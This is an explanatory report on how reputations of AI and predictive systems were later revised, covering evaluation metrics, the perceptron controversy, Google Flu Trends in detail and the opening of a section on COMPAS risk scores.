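# How celebrated and discredited AI systems were later reassessed

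## How an AI system earns a verdict, and how a verdict is tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, like the simpler statistical tools that came before them, acquire reputations early. A developer publishes a score or gives a demonstration, other researchers and reporters cite it, and soon most people who have heard of the system hold roughly the same opinion of it. The first verdict is the judgement that became widely accepted when a system's makers introduced it or when someone first tested it in public. Some first verdicts last, but others are replaced by a revised verdict, a later and also widely accepted judgement that contradicts the first or changes it substantially. Revised verdicts can themselves be revised later.

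The people who reach opposite verdicts on the same AI system a few years apart are often competent. Hype and carelessness explain some of the disagreement. But a test produces a number under particular conditions, and a verdict is usually a claim about what will happen under other conditions, so two people can agree on the number and still disagree about the system. They can also pick different numbers from the same test.

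### What the numbers measure

Many of the systems whose reputations have changed flag people or things that have a condition or will have it later. Four quantities describe how well they do this. The base rate is the share of a population in which the condition or event occurs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom a system flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition.

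Sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely. Suppose 5% of 1,000 people have a condition, and a test for it has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate. The test flags 45 of the 50 people with the condition and 95 of the 950 without it, so its PPV is 45 out of 140, or about 32%.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
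| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, is 45 out of 140, or 32%. A developer can correctly report that the test catches nine in ten cases while a nurse correctly complains that about two in three alarms are false.

The general formula shows where the gap comes from:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

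If a specialist clinic uses the same test on 1,000 patients, 30% of whom have the condition, the test produces 270 true alarms and 70 false ones, and the PPV rises to 79%. In 1,000 people from a general population with a base rate of 1%, the unchanged test produces 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, and the PPV drops to 8%.

Plain accuracy misleads in a different way when a condition is rare. The test in the table gives the right answer for 900 people out of 1,000, but a rule that flags nobody gives the right answer for 950. That rule is useless to the 50 people who have the condition, so its higher score is more a reason to doubt accuracy as a measure of rare events than to doubt the test. The rule is a crude example of a baseline, which is whatever an evaluator compares a system with, such as a simple statistical rule, current practice or an unaided human.

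Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the user chooses the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a system scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The yes-or-no test in the table, with ties counting as half, has an AUROC of 0.90. That would look strong in a paper's abstract, even though the test's PPV is 32%, because the base rate affects the PPV but not the AUROC.

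The AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. Dividing all of its predicted risks by ten would not change the ranking of patients, so the AUROC would stay the same. But the system would then report a 4% risk for a patient whose risk is 40%, and a doctor might well send that patient home.

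All of these figures depend on the reference standard, the measurement that evaluators treat as the truth when they score a system's outputs. It is often a human judgement with errors of its own. If the standard misses a real case that the system catches, evaluators count the system's correct answer as a false positive.

A proxy is a measurable outcome that stands in for the one that matters. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collected 28 deployments of AI and predictive systems that scored well but had poor results in use. In one, a healthcare algorithm predicted patients' costs as a proxy for how much care they needed, and the programme enrolled too few Black patients. A test scored against cost would not reveal this problem, because such an algorithm can predict cost very well and still misjudge how much care patients need.

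### From the test to use

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Trevor Pinch studied how engineers draw conclusions about a machine from test results. Marres and Stark (2020) recount in *Put to the Test* that Pinch thought tests play the role in technology that experiments play in science. Engineers cannot test a machine in every future use, so they infer from the test how it will perform. That inference holds only if the test resembles actual use in the respects that matter. Someone has to judge whether it does, and a critic who disputes that judgement can reopen the verdict even while accepting all the measurements.

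MacKenzie's example was the accuracy of intercontinental ballistic missiles. The United States fired its test missiles from California towards the Marshall Islands in the Pacific. In a nuclear war the missiles would have flown from other sites over other terrain, and no one could rehearse that. MacKenzie concluded that logic and physical reality alone do not explain why people routinely accept test results as fact. Acceptance also depends on conventions among accredited practitioners about what counts as an adequate test, and those conventions are always open to challenge. Politicians have taken advantage of this, including Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964, who made the supposed accuracy of missiles a campaign issue, according to *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's notes on the missile study.

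A serious challenge to a verdict names a particular difference between the test and the system's use, and other people can then check whether that difference matters. A verdict can therefore always be open to challenge without letting people reject any result they dislike.

The difference between an AI system's test score and its performance in use can sometimes be calculated exactly. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, expresses a system's average performance as the sum of its expected results on each problem, weighted by the probability that the problem comes up. Those probabilities can be different in use than on the test. Suppose a system answers 95% of easy questions correctly and 60% of hard ones. On a test with nine easy questions for every hard one, it scores 91.5%. Among users who ask easy and hard questions equally often, it scores 77.5%. Hernández-Orallo adds that research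 teams quite commonly choose the problems on which they evaluate their own method, which can make the supposed average closer to a best case.

The example is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build a system and the data it receives in use. Patients in another hospital may be older, or the scanner may come from a different manufacturer. The usual check is external validation, which means testing the system on data from places or times not used to build it. Preferably, people who did not build the system run the test. Psychologists have the same problem with their own tests. The tutorial *Designing and evaluating tasks to measure individual differences in experimental psychology* warns that a test's true value becomes apparent only in new, independent samples, and that the group that developed a test usually also collects the validation sample.

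Leakage also makes a test differ from real use, but it is harder to notice. It occurs when a model is developed or tested with information it would not have when making a real prediction. For example, a model that predicts which borrowers will default may look very accurate because its data includes the date the bank called in a debt collector. A common form in language models is contamination, where the training text already contained the test questions and their answers. A model with leakage can pass any number of tests on data from the same source, because each test has the same leak.

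Sometimes a maker deliberately designs a system to behave differently in testing than in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions while it ran. Using a system can also change what is being measured. Marres and Stark argue that many present-day tests take place within society and change the setting they run in, which the older sociology of testing left out. For example, if a warning leads someone to prevent an event, the records will show an alarm with no event after it, just as they would for a false alarm.

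### The perceptron: a dismissal reversed

The perceptron, an early learning machine, was praised and then dismissed, and its descendants were also dismissed before they became dominant. Frank Rosenblatt, a researcher at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, invented it with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. He and the Office presented it to reporters in Washington in July 1958. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reproduces the coverage, including a *New York Times* report that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

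The demonstration was much more modest. Rosenblatt simulated the perceptron on an IBM computer and showed it 100 squares, each at a random position on the left or right of a field. It named the correct side 97 times. Olazaran points out that the machine compared images by how far they overlapped on its grid of sensors, and did not recognise the squares as the same shape. Rosenblatt nevertheless told the *Times* that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. In MacKenzie's and Pinch's terms, this was a very long projection from a very small test. Rosenblatt later complained that the newspapers had behaved like "happy bloodhounds".

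A single-layer perceptron has a set of fixed detectors, each of which checks points on the grid and outputs 1 or 0. The perceptron multiplies each output by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights after mistakes. A theorem guarantees that this procedure will eventually find a correct set of weights if one exists, but for some tasks none does.

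The smallest such task is "exclusive or", which means answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on and no otherwise. Suppose the machine weighs only the two inputs themselves. Each input alone must push the total over the threshold, so each weight must be greater than the threshold. With neither input on, the total is zero and the answer must be no, so the threshold cannot be negative. But then the two weights together also exceed the threshold, so the machine wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on, and no amount of training can correct this.

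Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out limits of this kind for whole families of machines. The introduction to their book *Perceptrons* (1969) contains a short proof about connectedness, meaning whether a figure is all in one piece. The proof assumes that each detector covers only a small patch of the grid. It starts with a long figure in two pieces, for which the total must fall below the threshold. A small change at the left end joins the pieces, so it must raise the total above the threshold. A different change at the right end also joins them, so it must do the same. The figure is chosen so that making both changes together leaves it in two pieces again. The detectors at each end receive the same input as when only that end was changed, so both increases occur. The total is then higher than with either change alone, and the machine wrongly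 classifies the figure as connected.

Minsky and Papert also proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of active points is odd or even only if at least one of its detectors looks at every point on the grid. A perceptron with a detector that large no longer works just by combining many small, local observations.

These proofs are correct, but they concern machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Researchers already knew that extra units between input and output could get around the obstacle. For "exclusive or", one extra unit is enough if it fires only when both inputs are on and then strongly suppresses the output. But nobody had a good general method for training such units. Minsky and Papert proved little about networks with more layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem.

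Many readers concluded from the book that neural networks as a whole had no future. Olazaran argued, in the thesis and again in a 1996 article, that the proofs did not establish this. He attributes the conclusion's acceptance to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Symbolic AI had the support of funding agencies and benefited from the growing power of ordinary computers. By 1969 few people were left to answer the book. A group at Stanford University had moved on to signal processing, another at the Stanford Research Institute had switched to symbolic robotics, and Rosenblatt could not get money for large machines. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

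Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review, pointing out that the single-layer machine had only been a first step. He also noted that people are bad at the tasks in question, since no one can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd or even number of dots.

Papert, who co-wrote *Perceptrons*, later wrote in *One AI or Many?* (1988) that readers had taken the book as proof that the neural network approach was dead, when it had demonstrated "something much less than this". He conceded that it had been misleading to suggest that one-layer networks were the central issue.

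By then the revival was under way. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a version of back-propagation, a method that works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight in every layer contributed to it. In one demonstration, a small network learned "exclusive or" in 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle. Papert asked whether to be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly, and he thought the enthusiasm for the new methods was seriously exaggerated. This second dismissal now looks mistaken, since multilayer networks trained with back-propagation underlie today's language models.

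Olazaran claims somewhat more than the evidence supports. He argues that the winning side's technical superiority is a result of how a controversy ends, and so cannot explain why it ended. But the missing training method was a real gap, and the field recovered once researchers had filled it. Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that the hardware of the time could not have supported the machines Rosenblatt wanted, whatever the budget. In favor of Olazaran's account, some researchers who worked on back-propagation before 1986 met resistance within AI, as the account would predict. The narrower claim, that readers thought the 1969 proofs settled more than they did, is well supported, notably by Papert.

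The current verdict may also go too far. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls Minsky and Papert's remark about sterility the greatest misjudgement in the history of modern technology. The announcement of the piece quotes the remark but omits the part of the same sentence that invites others to reject it.

### What changes when a verdict changes

A verdict on an AI system can change because the system changed, because the evidence about it changed, or because people began to judge it by a different standard. These reasons are easy to confuse in an argument, and all three applied to the perceptron.

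The network that learned "exclusive or" in 1986 was a different system from the one in the 1969 theorems, so nobody has overturned the verdict on single-layer perceptrons, only its extension to their successors. The same confusion between a system and its successors arises whenever developers release new versions quickly. A good result from this year's version does not refute a bad result from an older one, and the bad result is weak evidence about the new version until someone repeats the test.

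The evidence also changed in the 1980s. Until then, the case against multilayer networks had rested largely on the lack of a training method and on the intuition of two experts, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. A working demonstration that such networks could be trained, even slowly, was stronger evidence than either.

Critics judged the perceptron by different standards. Minsky and Papert stressed that an ordinary serial computer can check connectedness with very little memory. Block compared the perceptron with human eyesight, and by that standard its failure to check connectedness hardly mattered. Standards can also change after a system succeeds. Hernández-Orallo describes the "AI effect", in which people stop regarding a task as a problem for AI once a machine has solved it without anything like full intelligence. A system can therefore lose esteem even if it works as well as it did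 at launch.

The eight cases that follow are influenza tracking from web searches, the scoring of criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending, mammography software, chest X-ray models, sepsis alerts, chip design, language models and AI coding tools. This report includes each one because its reputation changed or is still disputed, so the cases cannot show how often verdicts on AI systems are wrong, or whether praise fails more often than dismissal. The 28 deployments in Mondal and Bhardwaj have the same limitation, since all of them show a gap between score and usefulness. Estimating the rate would require listing systems at launch and following them for years, including the many whose first verdict held and that nobody saw a reason to write about again.

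## Google Flu Trends: estimating influenza from searches

Google Flu Trends was a free website that used people's Google searches to estimate how widespread influenza was. Google launched it for the United States in November 2008, extended it to 29 countries and closed it in August 2015. Reporters and public health experts praised it at launch, but by 2014 it had become a common example of how large data sets mislead. Other researchers then argued that the searches had always contained useful information and that the system's bad reputation was at least partly undeserved.

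Google Flu Trends was meant to estimate flu activity sooner than official reports did. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from thousands of healthcare providers on the share of visits for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. In 2008 these figures typically appeared one to two weeks late. People with symptoms often search the web before they see a doctor, and Google could count their searches within about a day.

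Google tried to estimate the CDC percentage, and nearly every later test used it as the reference standard. The percentage is only a proxy for influenza, because it includes patients whose fever and cough come from another virus and misses people with influenza who stay at home.

### How the 2008 system chose its searches

*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes the method. The team, from Google and the CDC, counted weekly searches in each state for the 50 million most common queries in the United States. They divided each count by the total number of searches in that state that week, so that growth in Google's traffic would not look like an epidemic.

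A program then tested each query separately as a predictor of the CDC percentage, with no information about which queries were related to illness. The official data covered 128 weeks in each of nine regions, or 1,152 points. For each query and region, the program fitted a model to three quarters of the weeks, measured how well its estimates correlated with the official figures in the remaining quarter, and repeated this until each quarter had served as the test. This gave 36 correlations per query, which the program averaged into a single score.

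The team ranked the queries by score and added them together from the top down. The total matched the official figures best with 45 queries. The match got sharply worse after the team added the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

The final model was small:

logit(I(t)) = α · logit(Q(t)) + ε

Here I(t) is the share of doctor visits in week t for influenza-like illness, Q(t) is the share of searches matching any of the 45 queries, and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds. A share of 2%, for example, has odds of 2 to 98 and a logit of about −3.9. Using log-odds keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%. The coefficient α, which was the same for every region, sets how strongly the estimate responds to searches. If α were 0.6, doubling the odds of a flu-related search would multiply the estimated odds of a flu-related visit by about 1.5.

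The finished model had one input and one coefficient. Google had used hundreds of machines and billions of searches to choose which queries to count.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested the model on 42 later weeks in each region, from March 2007 to May 2008. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. During that winter the team also sent its estimates to the CDC every week, one to two weeks ahead of the official reports. They wrote that the system was no replacement for traditional surveillance and warned that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates during a pandemic.

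Others were less careful. In *Algorithmic futures*, an anthropological study of Google Flu Trends, Duclos (2019) quotes Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, as saying in 2009 that many people believed the system could save 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 lives a year.

### What a correlation of 0.97 leaves out

It is easy to read a correlation of 0.97 as "97% accurate", but correlation does not measure accuracy in that sense. The correlation between estimates x and official figures y is

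r = cov(x, y) / (sd(x) · sd(y))

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two move together, and sd is the standard deviation, a measure of how much each one varies. Doubling every estimate doubles the covariance on top and doubles sd(x) underneath, and the two changes cancel. Suppose the true percentages over four weeks are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a system estimates 2, 4, 8 and 4. Its correlation with the truth is a perfect 1, although it reports twice as much illness as there is in every week.

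Adding a constant to every estimate doesn't change the correlation either. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, point out that estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

This complaint matters because the scale of the system's estimates drifted, while their correlation with reported flu levels stayed high in some of the periods when they were least accurate.

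### The failures, from 2009 to 2013

A new H1N1 influenza virus, "swine flu", reached the United States in the spring of 2009, a few months after the launch. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared the system's estimates with a decade of official records. They added up how far illness rose above its expected seasonal level during the spring wave. Google's estimates showed about 3% of the excess that the CDC recorded nationally. In New York City's worst week, influenza-like illness accounted for 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

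Cook, Conrad and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, examined the same failure in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011). Nearly half of the original model's search volume was for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, or their symptoms, and people searched for these less than expected. The outbreak also began in spring, when people with flu may use different search terms. They add that the official figures may have shifted too, because there is some evidence that mildly ill people went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks.

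The two papers disagree about the correlation. Cook and colleagues put it at 0.29 for the first wave, while Olson and colleagues report a national R² of 0.91, or a correlation of about 0.95, for a mostly overlapping period. Cook's team started counting four weeks earlier and left out the two weeks of heaviest media attention, which probably explains much of the gap. Correlation is a poor test of whether the model works if a few weeks can change it that much while the model misses almost the whole outbreak either way.

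Google replaced the model in September 2009. The new model used about 160 queries, up from about 40, and shared only 11 with the old one. It relied much more on searches for symptoms of influenza itself. Cook and colleagues report that its estimates had a correlation of 0.945 with official figures for the first wave. But Google had used data from that wave to build the model, so the correlation measures how well it fitted a known outbreak and is weak evidence of how well it would estimate the next one.

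The second wave, that autumn, was a fairer test, and the new model did reasonably well. It estimated the national peak at 7.1% of doctor visits, against an official 7.7%, though its estimate for New York City peaked three weeks early. Cook and colleagues concluded that both models had "performed well" before and during the pandemic, which seems inconsistent with the original model's record in the spring. In October 2014 the *New York Times*, in *The New Thing in Google Flu Trends Is Traditional Data*, still described 2009 as the system's triumph.

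From August 2011, Google's estimates exceeded the CDC's figures in 100 of the next 108 weeks, and in the first week of 2012 they were about 65% too high. Few people noticed until the following winter, when influenza arrived early and fairly hard. Google estimated that the illness peaked at 10.6% of doctor visits, while the official peak was 6.1% and came three weeks earlier. Olson and colleagues found that Google's estimate of excess illness for the 2012/13 season was 2.68 times the official one. The R² between Google's national estimates and the official figures that season was 0.90.

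Butler's *When Google got flu wrong* (*Nature*, February 2013) brought the overestimate to wide attention, but it also said that the estimates had "almost exactly matched" the CDC's data over time.

### What the critics thought had gone wrong

Google blamed heavy news coverage of a bad flu season, which its engineers argued had led healthy people to search for flu. Duclos describes how this could become a feedback loop, since news outlets published Google's own alarming charts and presumably prompted more searches.

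A group led by David Lazer of Northeastern University gave a different account in the journal *Science* in March 2014, and most later writers cite this critique. A follow-up by Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), restates the argument and extends it by a season. The group objected that media panics over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 had not produced similar errors, and that coverage of the 2012/13 season could not explain why the estimates were already far too high a year earlier.

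Their own diagnosis began with overfitting, which happens when a model matches chance patterns in its training data that will not recur. Google had searched 50 million queries for matches to 1,152 data points. Because neighbouring weeks resemble each other and influenza tends to reach the nine regions in the same part of the year, those points in effect described four winters, and many other things also rise every winter. Of the queries ranked 46th to 100th, 19 had nothing to do with influenza, and high school basketball was among the topics. The team's cut-off excluded these, but the screening could not distinguish a query that follows influenza from one that follows cold weather, and a query about bronchitis might follow either.

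Cook and colleagues had taken the model's good result on the held-out 2007–08 season as a sign that it was not overfitted. But that season was another ordinary winter, so a model that mostly detected winter would also have done well. The original model missed the spring 2009 outbreak, the first that could show whether it was detecting influenza or mostly winter.

Overfitting seems a less complete explanation for the run of overestimates that began in 2011, and critics pointed to changes in Google's search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" now returned possible diagnoses. Someone who searched for a symptom might therefore be prompted to search for influenza as well, which would raise the model's estimate of illness. Google announced 86 changes to search in June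 and July 2012 alone.

The critics called this "algorithm dynamics", a distribution shift caused by the company that supplies the data. It can make a model inaccurate even if the model itself has not changed. A search company has good reasons to keep changing its product, such as selling more advertising, and stable flu statistics are not among its priorities. Any model built on the logs of a commercial website has the same weakness.

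The evidence for this part of the diagnosis is circumstantial. The timing fits, and searches for flu treatments and for how to tell a cold from flu rose and fell with Google's errors. But Google never published its list of queries, so outsiders could neither check whether the affected searches were in the model nor rule out that news coverage caused some of the errors.

The easiest fault to demonstrate was that Google's estimates did not use the CDC's recent figures, which were public and only a couple of weeks old. Google's errors were also predictable, since if its estimate was too high one week, it was usually too high the next. The critics called the underlying attitude "big data hubris", the often unstated assumption that large new data sets can replace traditional data collection rather than supplement it.

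They showed the cost by comparing three sets of estimates. The mean absolute error, the average gap from the official figure regardless of direction, was:

- 0.486 percentage points for Google alone
- 0.311 for a model using only older CDC figures and the time of year
- 0.232 for a model combining both sources

The combined model works roughly as follows, where flu(t) is the official percentage for week t and google(t) is Google's estimate:

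flu(t) = a + b₁ · google(t) + b₂ · flu(t−2) + b₃ · [google(t−2) − flu(t−2)] + b₄ · [google(t−3) − flu(t−3)] + time of year

The terms in square brackets are Google's errors two and three weeks earlier. If Google's estimates have been three points too high, the model can learn to lower this week's estimate.

Old official figures were much more accurate than Google's estimates, so Google Flu Trends was failing as a standalone product against a very simple baseline. But its data was still useful, because adding Google's estimates to the official figures cut the remaining error by another quarter. The critics wrote in *Science* that the searches held a valuable signal, and in the follow-up they called the system "a triumph of big data engineering". This part of their argument spread much less widely than the phrase about hubris.

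### Google's repairs and the closure

Google revised the model again in 2013, damping sudden spikes that it attributed to news coverage. Lazer and colleagues found that the estimates for the following winter were better but still put the peak about 30% too high. Google's mean absolute error over 30 weeks was 0.211, close to the 0.233 for a model that used only official data and the time of year. Combining Google's estimates with the official data again gave the lowest error, 0.085. Thirty weeks of national data were too few to show that this improvement was statistically significant, but it was clear when the group pooled the CDC's regions.

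In October 2014 Google adopted the critics' main suggestion. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, announced a new US model that took in official CDC data as the season progressed. Google closed the public website less than ten months later. *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) gave no reason for the closure, but said that Google would give its search data directly to specialists, including the CDC, Columbia University and Boston Children's Hospital, so that they could build their own models.

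### The case for a second revision

Several groups had meanwhile reached the same result as the critics had with their third model. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, Preis and Moat (2014) estimated each week's illness from past official figures alone, then added Google's estimates and measured the improvement. They refitted both models every week, using only the most recent data, so that the weight on Google's estimates could change as search habits changed. Adding Google's estimates reduced the mean absolute error by 21.3% with a 16-week window. The reduction ranged from 16.0% with a 32-week window to 52.7% with a 4-week one. The largest figure somewhat overstates the value of Google's estimates, because a model fitted to only four weeks of official data is a weak baseline.

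Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) built a model called ARGO from Google's public search data and past flu activity. It outperformed every earlier tracking model based on Google searches, including the final version of Google Flu Trends.

The most direct defence came from Columbia University, one of the institutions that received Google's data. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) wrote that the system's reputation for failure was "probably misplaced", for two main reasons. First, earlier studies had compared Google's estimates with the CDC's final figures, which did not exist when officials had to make decisions. Some providers report late, so the CDC first publishes a provisional percentage and then revises it for weeks. A fair test would also measure the error in the provisional figures. Second, Google had offered its system as a supplement to official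 surveillance, but critics had mostly tested it as a substitute.

Kandula and Shaman could run the comparison because they had an archive of the provisional figures. Their main measure was mean squared error, which gives large errors heavy weight by squaring each error before averaging.

| Seasons | Google's error | Error of first official figure | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009/10 to 2014/15, without 2012/13 | 0.364 | 0.143 | 2.5 |
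| 2012/13 only | 5.847 | 0.175 | 33 |
| All six (simple average of the seasons) | 1.27 | 0.15 | 8.4 |

The provisional figures were wrong, as Kandula and Shaman suspected, but much less wrong than Google's. Even when they excluded the season that ruined the system's reputation, its squared error was 2.5 times that of the provisional figures. The gap is smaller in ordinary units, since the square root of 2.5 is about 1.6, and they found a ratio of 1.8 when they measured errors as a proportion of the true value. Still, this part of their evidence supports the critics.

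The same paper contains a better argument for Google. Google's estimate for a week was ready when the week ended, six days before the first official figure. Until that figure came out, an official had to choose between Google's estimate and a forecast from the previous weeks' official data. Kandula and Shaman made such forecasts with a standard statistical method. They also corrected Google's estimates with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the latest official figures and Google's estimates for the current and three preceding weeks.

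| Seasons | Google as published | Forecast from official data | Google after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010/11, 2011/12, 2013/14 and 2014/15 | 0.382 | 0.301 | 0.215 |
| 2012/13 | 5.753 | 0.431 | 0.617 |

By this comparison, the published estimates were only moderately worse than the official-data forecast in ordinary seasons, and they were better in 2014/15. The correction cut Google's error by 44% in the four seasons, leaving it well below that of the official-data forecast. For 2012/13, the abstract gives a reduction of 80%, but the figures in the table imply 89%. Either way, a simple check against recent official data would have prevented the system's most embarrassing result. But the corrected estimate was still worse than the official-data forecast, so the searches did not help estimate flu levels for the current week that season.

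Kandula and Shaman also say that corrected Google estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first figures. Their tables do not support this. The 0.301 they use for comparison matches the error of their one-week-ahead forecasts. The CDC's first figures had an error of about 0.14 over the same four seasons, compared with 0.215 for the corrected estimates. The correction made a usable estimate available six days sooner, but it was less accurate than the CDC's. The claim of greater accuracy has still spread, and is repeated in *Bring back Google Flu Trends*, a blog post from after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

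When Kandula and Shaman added the extra week of corrected estimates to forecasts of the next one to four weeks, the mean squared error fell by about a fifth, from 0.761 to 0.605. The error fell by about 10% for forecasts one week ahead and by 19% to 25% for those two to four weeks ahead, though forecasts got slightly worse in two of the ten regions. Uncorrected estimates added large errors to the forecasts in 2012/13 and made little difference in the other seasons.

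"Probably misplaced" is half right. The website deserved most of its bad reputation because the public and the press saw its uncorrected numbers, which were least accurate during the outbreaks when people most needed them. Excluding 2012/13 makes sense for describing a typical season, but a surveillance system has to work in unusual ones. Many people were wrong, however, to draw the broader conclusion that searches are useless for tracking influenza, since the critics' own 2014 results had already contradicted it.

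### A rule with one data point

Katsikopoulos and colleagues drew a harsher lesson. They tested what they call the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's percentage will equal the most recent official one:

prediction(t) = official figure(t − 1)

The rule has no coefficients to estimate and needs no computer. From March 2007 to August 2015, its mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. That comparison applied the rule to the CDC's final figures, which nobody had at the time, a problem Kandula and Shaman had criticized in earlier studies. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison with the figures as first published, the error was 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends. The rule also did better across all ten surveillance regions.

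Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and colleagues argue that simple rules do well when conditions change quickly, because a rule that ignores the distant past cannot be misled by it. Their rule predicted that the share of doctor visits related to flu would equal the most recent figure available. When swine flu arrived in spring 2009, the rule adjusted within a week or so, while Google's model was still relying on patterns from earlier winters.

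Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, agreed that simple rules should be the standard comparison but doubted that simplicity made this one accurate. Her title suggests adaptability as the alternative. Preis and Moat's models were complex, but they adapted every week and did well. Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, objected that the rule gives a single number with no indication of uncertainty. A hospital deciding how many beds to keep free needs to know how bad next week could plausibly get. They also noted that combining several models had produced more accurate influenza forecasts than individual models had.

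The rule is also always a week behind. It does well on average because the percentage changes little in most weeks, but it cannot detect a rise before it appears in the official figures. Google built Flu Trends to give that early warning, though its system was no better at this in the spring of 2009.

The result is also compatible with the case for using search data. Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared their one-line rule with Google's published estimates, which had already proved less accurate than older official data in 2014. They did not test it against a model that combines searches with official figures. Preis and Moat, and Kandula and Shaman, compared such models with baselines that used official data alone, and found that adding searches usually reduced the error. The rule's performance is strong evidence that Google should have compared its model with something similar before launch,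 which would have been much more informative than a correlation of 0.97.

### Search data since the closure

Google handed over its data, which moved the work to research groups and made it less visible. Kandula and Shaman report that their search-based estimates had no large errors in the 2017/18 and 2018/19 seasons, even though both had unusually large and long outbreaks. This is encouraging, particularly because the 2012/13 season had raised the fear that search data would fail whenever influenza was severe.

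COVID-19 then changed how people search for illness. *Bring back Google Flu Trends* notes that searches for "flu" in the spring of 2020 were far from matching influenza levels, which were normal for the time of year. It still argues that public health agencies should use search data, combined with other sources and continually readjusted, but concedes that the pandemic made reliable systems harder to build.

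None of the accuracy tests above covers a season after 2018/19, so they cannot show how much searches would add to influenza forecasts in 2025 or 2026. Search habits and Google's search engine have both changed since then.

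## COMPAS: scoring the risk of reoffending

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants and convicted offenders on how likely they are to commit another crime. US courts, jails and probation departments use the scores to help decide whom to release and how closely to supervise them. Reformers first welcomed COMPAS and similar tools as a way to lock up fewer people and rely less on judges' instincts. Then *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the non-profit news organization ProPublica, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Much of the public and many researchers came to accept this. Others have since found mistakes in the investigation, though not in its best-known numbers, and still disagree about what those numbers mean.

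### What the scores are and why courts wanted them

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded its maker, Northpointe (later renamed Equivant), in 1989. COMPAS draws on 137 questions. Staff fill in some answers from criminal records, and the defendant answers the rest, such as whether a parent ever went to prison or whether a hungry person has a right to steal. Race is not among the questions.

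COMPAS gave defendants in Broward County, Florida, separate scores for their risk of committing any new offence, committing a violent offence and missing a court date. Each score runs from 1 to 10. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The scores rank people against a local population, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

Reformers wanted an alternative to cash bail and unaided human judgement. Under cash bail, a defendant who cannot pay stays in jail while a richer one facing the same charge goes home. A low risk score gave a judge a reason to release someone who had no money. Psychologists had also repeatedly found since the 1950s that statistical rules predict behaviour at least as well as professionals relying on experience.

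A court-appointed monitor had overseen Broward County's crowded jails since 1994. In 2008, instead of building another jail, the sheriff's office decided to use COMPAS scores to identify people it could safely release. Virginia introduced a different risk tool for sentencing in 2002. Angwin and colleagues report that in 2014 Virginia judges sent nearly half of the nonviolent offenders they assessed with that tool to alternatives to prison.

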